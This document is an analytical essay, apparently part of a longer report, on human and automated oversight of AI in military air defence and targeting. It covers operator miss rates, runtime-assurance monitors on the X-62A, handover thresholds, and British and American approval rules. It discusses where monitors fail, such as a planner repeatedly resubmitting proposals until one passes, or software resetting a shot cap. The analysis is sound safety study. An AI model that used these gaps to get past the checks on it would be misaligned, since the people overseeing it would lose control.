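Supervisors sometimes overrule a machine even when it reports high confidence. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

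Petrov explained his reasons to David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999). He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. The Soviet ground radars, which worked separately from the satellites, had detected nothing. He therefore had grounds for doubt that were independent of the faulty equipment, and some minutes to think. The Patriot crews had much less time and much less independent evidence.

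Petrov's is a single case, and it is famous because it ended well. He later said he had been about 50-50 on whether the warning was real. Another officer with the same information might have passed the warning on as genuine, and the system's design did not ensure that the officer on duty would be sceptical. The ground radars were also a weak test at first, because they could not have detected missiles from America for several minutes, until they rose above the horizon.

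### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, most of them children. Because US forces were using Maven to find targets at the time, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had selected the school and whether a person had verified the target.

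Reporting so far on the strike on the Minab school in Iran points mainly to human error. Former military officials blamed out-of-date data that people had prepared and supplied to Maven, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, cites *New York Times* reporting that US forces had not necessarily used Maven's language-model tools for the strike. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. By mid-September the Trump administration had not published the findings of the Pentagon's investigation or directly accepted responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

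An analyst recorded in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note went unseen, partly because military computer systems did not share data, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account in September, reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said that US forces had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it. It concluded that they had acted recklessly and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

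The case therefore cannot count as an error by a learned system that a supervisor missed. It is still relevant to the miss rate, because a reviewer who checks a proposed target against the database that produced it will find that they match. The school had a website and was active on social media, so a search outside the military's systems could have exposed the mistake. According to NDTV, some targeting experts now want software to compare targets with public maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

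### Ways to lower the miss rate

Independent information directly addresses the problem of shared data, but it helps only with the errors it can reveal. The air base could, for example, add a receiver for the transponder signals that many aircraft send out. In the illustrative figures, 40 of the 50 yearly false alarms are paragliders, which rarely carry transponders, so even a perfect transponder check would remove at most the other 10. The operator would still have to stop 39 of the remaining 40, a permitted miss rate of 2.5% instead of 2%. A phone line to the local flying club might help more, since most of the false alarms are paragliders.

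Adding a second operator also helps less when both tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of errors independently, the pair misses only 1%, which would satisfy the commander. If the second misses half of the errors that got past the first, the pair misses 5%. Two people looking at the same screen are likely to be closer to the second case.

Training on staged errors has some experimental support. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, and a study of 24 people cannot establish how much a military crew would improve. The TAID Working Group adds that operators have to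 adjust their expectations when developers change the system. At the air base, a new version of the network might label paragliders correctly but mislabel something the crew has never practised on.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs, in which people had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Among 199 participants, the three designs as a group reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so crews under pressure may well try to bypass them.

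Having the operator judge a track before seeing the network's label is awkward at the air base, because the operator receives only tracks that the network has labelled hostile. The base could mix in tracks labelled "other" and hide all the labels until the operator had judged the tracks. If it added one such track for every recommendation, a busy hour with 40 recommendations would require 80 checks, which would take 160 minutes.

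Protected review time means that the system may not present more recommendations than its operators can properly check. At two minutes each, the absolute limit is 30 an hour per operator, and 15 is more realistic if recommendations must not wait long. The argument for such a limit is mostly arithmetical, since experiments have not established how much the miss rate in air defence falls when operators get a given number of extra seconds. With a limit in place, the base must also decide beforehand what happens to the recommendations above it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. An operator who formally approves 40 engagements an hour but has time to examine only 30 is in that position.

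The same researchers separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies the record over weeks and changes the system. At the air base, an analyst who reviewed a year of refused recommendations would see that most concerned paragliders. If engineers fixed that fault without creating another, the network's errors would fall from 50 to 10 per 10,000 civil tracks, and the operator could miss 10% of them and still meet the commander's limit. But the remaining errors would occur less than once a month across all five crews, and would be harder to catch because they were so rare.

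## Operating limits, runtime monitors and handover to a person

If the air base cannot rely on its operators to stop 49 out of 50 false alarms, it can still limit the consequences of a false alarm. The simplest way is to restrict what the system may do, however high the network's confidence score is.

### Limits on place, time, targets and shots

Suppose the base expects a swarm attack and delegates within limits by letting its counter-drone system fire without approval. The order might let the system fire at most four times in the next ten minutes, only within three kilometres of the control tower and only at objects below 300 metres.

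The cap of four shots gives the firmest guarantee. Even if the network is wrong every time, the base can make at most four wrongful engagements, whatever the error rate. Loading only four interceptors is safer than counting shots in software, because a software fault cannot then cause a fifth shot. But the cap does not limit the harm from each shot, and it covers only one base. If five bases use the same network and cap, the same fault could cause 20 wrongful engagements in an evening.

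The time limit also caps the number of shots. If the launcher needs 30 seconds to reload, it can fire only about 20 times in ten minutes. A short period also exposes fewer civil aircraft. At 10,000 civil tracks a year, the base sees an average of 1.1 an hour, or 0.19 in ten minutes, so even a network that labelled every civil track hostile would cause about one wrongful engagement in five such periods. The rate would be higher when civil traffic is heavier, such as on a sunny Saturday.

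Limiting where the system can engage targets restricts who it can hit. If the base has closed the airspace within three kilometres, few civil aircraft should be there. The limit depends on the system locating the target correctly, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming, and debris may still fall outside the closed area.

A limit on target type works only if something simpler than the network can check it. The 300-metre ceiling rules out an airliner passing overhead as a target, which would be the most severe error. It does not protect paragliders below that height, which cause most of the false alarms, or a light aircraft coming in to land. If the order said "military drones only", the network would decide what counted as a military drone, and the limit would fail whenever the network mistook something else for one.

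All these limits also weaken the defence. Four shots cannot stop a swarm of ten, and an enemy who knows the cap can send four cheap decoys first. The commander can renew the authorisation, but a person has to make that decision. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) distinguishes a "command entity", always a human in authority, from a "control entity", which may be a person or software and can authorise another control entity. If the base let software reset the shot counter, the system could keep firing beyond the four-shot cap without a person renewing the authorisation.

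Flight testers use many such limits at once. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural-network flight controller. It restricted the flights to daylight, a test range, two-aircraft formations and scenarios planned in advance.

### How a runtime monitor works

Some limits must be enforced continuously, because an aircraft can cross a boundary in seconds. Runtime assurance does this by putting a small conventional program between the learned system and the machinery it controls. The learned system, or primary controller, proposes an action, such as a left turn. A runtime monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed and calculates whether the turn would keep it within fixed limits. If so, the turn goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, a conventional backup controller takes over and flies a simple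 recovery, and the primary controller regains control once the aircraft is safe. Engineers call the basic design the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces it to work by Sha in 2001.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that break no rule from the smaller set from which the system can keep obeying the rules.

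The margin must cover the distance the drone travels while the monitor reacts and the backup brakes. A drone flying at speed v and braking at a rate a takes a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 30 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 90 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 15 metres, so the margin must be at least 105 metres.

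The US Air Force already uses such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, to protect human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As the instructor shouted "recover" for the third time, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without needing to detect why the pilot was not responding.

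Runtime assurance is attractive for neural networks because a monitor responds to unsafe behaviour whatever its cause. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an airworthiness notice, warns that learned functions typically fail to meet all the usual software verification criteria and may need specific architectures. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup by conventional means. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat this verification when the primary controller changes. They also caution that a monitor does not replace confidence in the primary controller, and that its guarantees no longer hold if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the model used to design it.

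### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The best-documented military trials used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified to fly experimental software. Defense One (2024) reported that the team made 21 test flights with learned controllers from December 2022 through September 2023, under a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), describes dogfights against a crewed F-16 in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

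A conventional system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitored the learned controllers. According to The Air Current, it checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The school left this system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning.

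The pilots never had to use their own switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they never had to take control in the run-up either, although it places the 21 flights before the dogfights. At 95% confidence, 21 flights without a takeover would rule out only a takeover rate above about 13% per flight. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the flights did not test one fixed system. Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips fired.

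The early simulations also showed why engineers have to specify some limits separately. The learned controllers consistently beat human pilots, but nothing in the simulations stopped them from overloading the airframe, so engineers added the structural limits before live flights. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues on the first live flights, but some differences from the simulated results.

A controller can stay within its limits and still surprise the crew. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, learned controllers flew the X-62A on about six live flights to evade simulated missiles. To go left, one of them banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats, Aerospace America reported. A monitor that checks load and altitude would stop such a manoeuvre only if it broke one of those limits.

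The Test Pilot School has also tested a gentler kind of monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 with a system that gradually mixes in the backup's commands instead of switching to them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the safe region, and β is a constant that engineers tune. At the edge, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. When βh reaches 3, the backup's share falls to 5%.

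A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position, and the team counted all 14 test points as successes. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and did not cross the virtual fences. It exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because the real control surfaces respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. It also bounced mildly near the altitude limits when the pilot kept trying to break them.

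These were the developers' own tests, and the lead researcher runs a company that builds such safety systems. The tests also involved a human pilot rather than a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a monitor over a neural-network controller, but only in simulation, on a model of the X-62A. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school tested safety rules for holding autonomous aircraft to limits set by the user, but it gives no results.

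### What a monitor cannot check

A runtime monitor can compare altitude, speed and position with set limits because ordinary instruments measure them, so it can keep a weapon out of a mapped no-fire zone. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is civilian, so checking the AI's classification would require a second classifier, whose errors would be as hard to predict as those of the first.

This limitation matters more as learned systems take on more of the task. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent on the X-62A made 27 intercepts over eight flights using an operational sensor. Flight limits would keep such an aircraft from crashing but would not stop it from chasing the wrong target. Monitors for self-driving cars have a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes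 that existing monitors mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and feasible manoeuvres, and it proposes also checking whether a command still allows the vehicle to complete its mission.

A better-designed monitor would not solve the problem if the sensors cannot tell two situations apart. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, prove a lower limit on the errors. Suppose two situations require different decisions. Let δ be how distinguishable they are to the sensors, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Let α be the risk that the monitor allows an unsafe action, and β the chance that it blocks a justified one. Then

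α + β + δ ≥ 1

For example, a lorry full of ammunition and a lorry full of refugees may look identical from the air, which makes δ 0. A monitor that allows 90% of justified attacks on ammunition lorries must then also allow at least 90% of attacks on refugee lorries. If an extra sensor raises δ to 0.3, that minimum falls to 60%. A stricter rule can reduce wrongful attacks only by blocking more justified ones. Operators face the same trade-off when real drones and false alarms look alike.

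The draft also points out that a monitor relying on statistical tests is more likely to let an unsafe proposal through if a planner keeps submitting new ones after each rejection. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. A fixed rule such as a minimum altitude does not have this weakness as long as the altimeter is accurate.

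### When to call a person

Since no monitor can settle whether a target is civilian, some cases have to go to a person. The base can decide which ones by comparing two costs. Let p be the estimated chance that the network's recommendation is wrong, C_wrong the cost of acting on a wrong recommendation, and C_review the cost of a review, including the delay. Acting without review costs p × C_wrong on average. A review by someone who catches every error costs C_review. The base should therefore call a person when

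p × C_wrong > C_review

If a wrongful engagement costs 10,000 and a review costs 1, in illustrative units, the threshold for p is 1/10,000, or 0.0001.

Real reviewers miss some errors. If m is the conditional miss rate, the average cost with a review becomes C_review + m × p × C_wrong, and the review is worthwhile only when

p > C_review / ((1 − m) × C_wrong)

With a miss rate of 60%, the threshold is 1/(0.4 × 10,000), or 0.00025. The table compares the average costs, assuming that reviewers never refuse a correct recommendation.

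| Chance of error (p) | No review | Perfect review | Review that misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.00025 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 61 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 1 | 301 |

The base should call a poor reviewer less often than a good one because each review prevents less harm. This raises the threshold for review, but the cases below it are no safer than before. In cases above the threshold, being sent for review does not make the remaining risk acceptable either. At a 5% chance of error, review by this operator is better than no review but still leaves an average loss of 301. If letting a real drone through counts as a loss of 200 on the same scale, refusing the recommendation without review gives an average loss of 0.95 × 200, or 190, which is lower than the loss from reviewing it or from accepting it unreviewed.

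If 50 of the air base's 1,000 recommendations are false alarms, the average chance of error is 0.05, far above both thresholds. At these costs the operator has to review every recommendation, unless the network can reliably pick out the ones whose chance of error is below 0.0001 or 0.00025.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

A network's confidence scores are calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that it is right on 99% of the tracks it scores at 99%. The handover rule needs far better calibration than most people would think to require. Suppose the network is 99.995% confident about a track, which implies a 0.00005 chance of error and no need to call anyone. If that score is too high by 0.01, the true chance of error is about 0.01, and the average loss from acting without review is 100 instead of 0.5. A calibration error of 0.01 is 100 times the first threshold and 40 times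 the second, so we cannot use a score with that much error to tell which side of either threshold a case falls on.

Checking the scores that precisely takes a lot of data. Testers need about 12,000 of the most confident recommendations in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate among such recommendations is below 0.00025.

The result would hold only while conditions stayed the same. *GURU* cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues for the finding that uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift, which is when an operator most needs them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a shift may leave the system safe for now but invalidate the data engineers used to set a threshold, so they can no longer justify that threshold.

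Such shifts can be ordinary. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an interceptor trained with 40 to 50 position updates a second, although earlier flight tests had supplied only 10 to 20. Each training engagement also ended when the interceptor reached its target, but in real flight against a virtual target it flew straight through and then turned aggressively to find the target again.

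A separate detector can look for inputs unlike the training data, however confident the network is. Suppose 100 of the base's 10,000 civil tracks a year are of a kind missing from training, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Operators then receive 590 flags a year, of which 95 are correct. They can handle about eleven flags a week, but the detector still misses five unfamiliar objects a year. The 95% figure is also uncertain, because testers can measure it only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of.

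The base can still use confidence scores to rank cases, because even badly calibrated scores may put the riskier recommendations near the top, where the operator can start. Some conditions, such as a missing camera image or signs of jamming, should trigger a call regardless of the score. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar rule for certified systems, in which a monitor starts a manoeuvre that minimises risk when conditions, such as extreme weather, fall outside the range the certificate covers.

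### When stopping is dangerous

A delivery robot or a small four-rotor drone can stop and wait for help. In earlier tests of the Guardrails system, one such drone flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour stopped before reaching a virtual fence. An F-16 cannot stop in the air, so Singletary and colleagues chose a level 180-degree turn as its backup manoeuvre. The turn keeps the aircraft away from the fence and the ground but does not account for nearby aircraft, and the team lists collision avoidance as future work.

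A person can take over safely only if there is enough time. In the air-base example, a proper check takes two minutes, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 2.4 kilometres. If the system first alerts the operator when the drone is 2 kilometres away, the drone arrives before the check is finished. As with the car near the wall, the system has not yet broken a rule, but it is too late to prevent a failure. The system has to alert the operator earlier, or the base needs a fallback that works without a person. The X-62A carries a safety pilot who can take over, but nobody can take over an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its radio link.

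Switching the counter-drone system off during an attack may be the worst option. If it shut down whenever it detected an unfamiliar object, an enemy could disable it by sending one. The base could instead fall back in stages, for example by jamming drones rather than shooting at them, or by firing only within a smaller radius and only at objects that conventional radar rules classify as threats. These measures will let some drones through. The commander should choose between them before the attack, because nobody can weigh them properly in the seconds after a monitor trips.

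The handover rule can account for time pressure in the penalty it assigns to each review. If delay raises that penalty from 1 to 50, an operator with a 60% miss rate should see only cases where the chance of error is above 1.25%. This would stop reviews from holding up the defence, but it would also let more wrongful engagements through. Tighter limits on where the system can fire and how many shots it can take are therefore most useful when operators have the least time.

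### Logs, updates and renewed approval

All these controls depend on records. The interceptor's developers suspected that a poor estimate of the target's position had affected one flight, but they could not confirm this because they had not logged the estimate. The air base should record the network's score, the monitor's decision and the operator's decision, all timestamped from the same clock, along with what engineers need to replay a track.

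Logs can also help detect distribution shift early. The base expects about one false alarm a week. If false alarms occur independently, five or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in five years, so five in a week is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If a shift quadrupled the error rate, the base would reach this trigger after about three weeks on average. This assumes that operators recognise the false alarms. If they miss 60%, most will not be counted, and the base will need someone to check the recordings afterwards.

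Runtime assurance helps most when software is updated. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched autonomy software on the X-62A in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for two programmes within hours of each other. This was safe because the aircraft's own limits did not depend on which software was flying it. Wan and colleagues prove that a monitor's guarantee can still hold after any replacement of the learned component, even during operation, but only if that component cannot bypass the monitor and the backup remains sound.

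The air base can therefore install a new network behind the same altitude and no-fire checks without verifying those checks again. Engineers still have to measure the network's false alarm rate and the calibration of its confidence scores before anyone relies on them, because no monitor controls the false alarm rate and retraining may upset the calibration. Any change to the monitor, the limits or the backup needs a full review, because the rest of the safety argument depends on them.

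One cautious approach is to run the new network silently beside the old one for a few weeks and have people examine every track on which the two networks disagree. The commander could then approve the new one with a lower cap on shots, and raise the cap as evidence builds up. The base should keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues for extending this approach to the whole safety case, so that evidence from service can strengthen or overturn what engineers claimed at delivery. Defence has no settled procedure for this yet. Sofia and colleagues place the demonstration of incremental certification, in which assessors would re-examine only what an update affects, between 2027 and 2029.

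## What British, American and European defence rules require

Whether the air base may use its network, with an operator, a cap on shots and a plan for updates, depends on which country's base it is. Governments differ over what makes a project need stricter oversight, who approves it and which changes call for a new review. They all require little evidence that the human supervisor is effective. None of the defence rules below requires a measured conditional miss rate, though a determined British reviewer could find grounds to demand one.

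### Britain's directive on AI

Version 1.1 of JSP 936, from November 2024, applies to AI that the British armed forces build or buy for a specific defence need. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

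The directive contains no list of forbidden systems. In the ministry's view, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, so even a weapon that chose its own targets could comply. It would need "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry does not define either phrase by a number or a single form of oversight. For every agreed context of use, it requires an account of where people are involved and who is accountable. If the commander at the air base may switch from approval before action to supervision with veto against a swarm, the account would need an entry for each.

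The ministry wants human involvement throughout a system's life, including design and testing. That makes sense when a system is allowed to act within set limits, because the useful human decisions come before launch. But a team could also document this involvement by listing the people who chose training data and signed off tests, even if nobody can stop a particular wrongful engagement. A reviewer could object that the ministry wants control over the system's "operation and effects", which good training data alone does not provide.

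Each use of AI gets one of five ratings for what the ministry calls ethical risk, a term that covers physical harm as well as unfairness. The team assesses impact and likelihood together, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
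| Moderate or Minor | The organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

A high rating can send a project to ministers even if its cost alone would not. But the directive has no scales for impact or likelihood. The ministry left those to a second volume of guidance, so a team with only the first volume cannot tell whether one wrongful engagement a year counts as Severe, Major or Moderate.

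Projects with kinetic effects (physical force) and projects that are novel or contentious merit "special attention". Teams must refer them to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition covers weapons too or only the other projects in the same sentence. If it covers weapons, the unit might never see a weapon whose rating the operator had brought down to Moderate.

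### Why the British rating can be circular

The ministry bases approval on residual risk, which it assesses as if all controls were "in place and working as intended". In the illustrative figures, the network by itself would cause 50 wrongful engagements a year, which would almost certainly be rated at least Critical. The team then lists the operator as a control. An operator who works as intended stops 49 of the 50, leaving one. Suppose this lowers the rating to Major, so a committee approves the project rather than the second permanent secretary. If the operator in fact misses 60% of the false alarms, the base will have 30 wrongful engagements a year, and the second permanent secretary should have made the decision.

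The reasoning is circular because the team assumes that the operators would pass a trial, which is what the approver most needs to question. Because of that assumption, the project has not gone to the senior official who might have demanded the trial.

There is still a decent case for using residual risk. Almost any weapon would be Critical without its safeguards, so ratings based on inherent risk would put nearly all weapons in the top category and give teams no credit for making a weapon safer. Residual risk ratings assume that safeguards work, which is reasonable for a mechanical lock with a long test record but not for an operator whom nobody has tested.

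The same assumption could also reduce the evidence that a team has to produce. The UK Ministry of Defence wants performance targets met with a confidence that matches "the risk associated with failure". A team that reads this as residual risk can argue that a good operator makes extensive testing unnecessary. Another clause supports a different reading, because it ties assurance to the risk from "incorrect AI outputs", and an output is already incorrect before the operator sees it. On this reading, the base would need evidence suited to a risk of 50 wrongful engagements a year. The second reading is better because a team cannot use it to justify less testing on the strength of an untested control.

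Other compulsory clauses partly correct the problem. Teams must constrain the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function, so that they can quantify the risk better. The cap of four shots does this even if the operator performs badly. Teams must also write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in testing. The air base could make a 2% conditional miss rate one of those criteria and test it with staged false alarms. But a team could equally choose a criterion such as whether operators can read the screen. The ministry also concedes that its existing human-factors process does not specifically address AI.

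Two further clauses are weaker than they sound. The ministry requires assurance of the human/AI team as a whole only where people and software learn from each other in joint training. It also recommends that an expert make additional checks on the AI's output for important or risky decisions, but nobody has measured how often that expert would miss an error.

The senior official can review the system later, because the board of each major defence organisation must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit. A sceptical reader of the statement could then ask how often the operators had caught staged errors.

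### What forces a new British review

A team must repeat the risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest that the overall risk has changed. It must re-examine how people exercise control whenever the context of use changes, and prove that the system still performs after a substantial change to the hardware or operating system. When a system moves from developers to users, the senior officer responsible for AI in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the force must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

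Most of these triggers concern the software and its surroundings. A new flying club near the air base should prompt a new rating, because the ministry also requires users to monitor whether the system is still inside its operating envelope. If the base replaced experienced operators with new ones, or gave each operator twice as many recommendations, the miss rate could rise sharply even with the same network and traffic. The ministry recommends that teams keep re-evaluating the effects on the workforce, but it does not name a change of crew or workload as a reason to repeat the rating, so such a change might not prompt one.

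### The American directive on autonomous weapons

American rules start from the weapon's degree of autonomy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive's most recent update to January 2023. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify a level, because one that suits a warship's missile defence would not suit a patrol in a town.

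In the United States, an autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. These reviews are in addition to the testing and reviews that every weapon goes through, according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary may waive one or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

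The air base could face this review or avoid it, depending on how it uses the same network.

| Use at the air base | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Approval before action, on a weapon with no autonomous mode | Not required, because the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| Supervision with veto, against a time-critical or saturation attack on the base | Not required, if the weapon selects only materiel targets |
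| Delegation within limits, with nobody able to intervene | Required twice, unless waived |

The exemption in the second row has a weakness, because it depends on what a weapon is meant to attack and does not account for the harm when it attacks something else. A weapon designed to select drones qualifies because drones are materiel, even though its network could mistake a paraglider for a drone and target a person.

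The American rules therefore give credit for the operator much as the British ones do. These officials need not review a network that errs on 1 civil track in 200, as long as someone has to consent or can intervene during a defence of the base. The network still goes through ordinary testing, legal review and the software grading of MIL-STD-882E. The Department of Defense also wants interfaces that trained operators can easily understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training in the system's limits. These are sensible conditions for catching errors, and a realistic operational test may well show how operators perform, but the department does not require testers to report what share of the errors the operators caught.

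A modified weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures make it fundamentally different. Smaller changes lead to further testing. A monthly retraining of the air base's network would almost certainly count as a small change, even if it created a new blind spot.

Targeting software raises a further difficulty because the directive is about weapons, and a platform such as Maven can recommend targets without firing anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover many of the errors that cause harm when a person approves a faulty recommendation. But senior officials could also have so many planning tools to review that they examined none of them properly,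 unless the new definition distinguished software that ranks targets from software that draws maps.

### The doctrine of April 2026 and the missing update

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to strike, without publicly disclosing the change. Bloomberg revealed the revision in a report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting, the speed of war and of adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

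A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but neither Directive 3000.09 nor the doctrine's plans for the future guarantees it. The newest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders depend on one news organisation's account of the newer text. Commanders use doctrine to understand how the force expects to fight, but the directive still determines which weapons need senior approval.

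President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. Just Security still treated the update as pending on 24 July, and press accounts of the UN talks in September described only the 2023 text. An unpublished version may exist, since the president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

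The memorandum indicates that the updated directive must ensure AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The White House defines controllability as the "ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". An operator with a working abort button has that ability even if he misses 60% of the errors. Robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is more than the British ministry expects of any software. The president also gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. If American rules ever include a measure of how well humans supervise AI, those methods would be a natural place for it.

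Critics worry more about the speed of the rewrite than about any published wording. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what would offset the risks if a new directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. Congress may also set its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of such rules in July, though the panel's vote does not make them law.

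The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will field many of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial capability. Its planners were to consult Congress by the end of December on the powers it needs, including over acquisition. They wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass legislation. Who approves an autonomous weapon may therefore change before the directive does.

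### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September is directly relevant to an American air base. It changes the approval process but not the rules on operational use, according to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Once a system has had a weapons safety review, a service may review the same configuration again for the same purpose only if a significant change has made it riskier.

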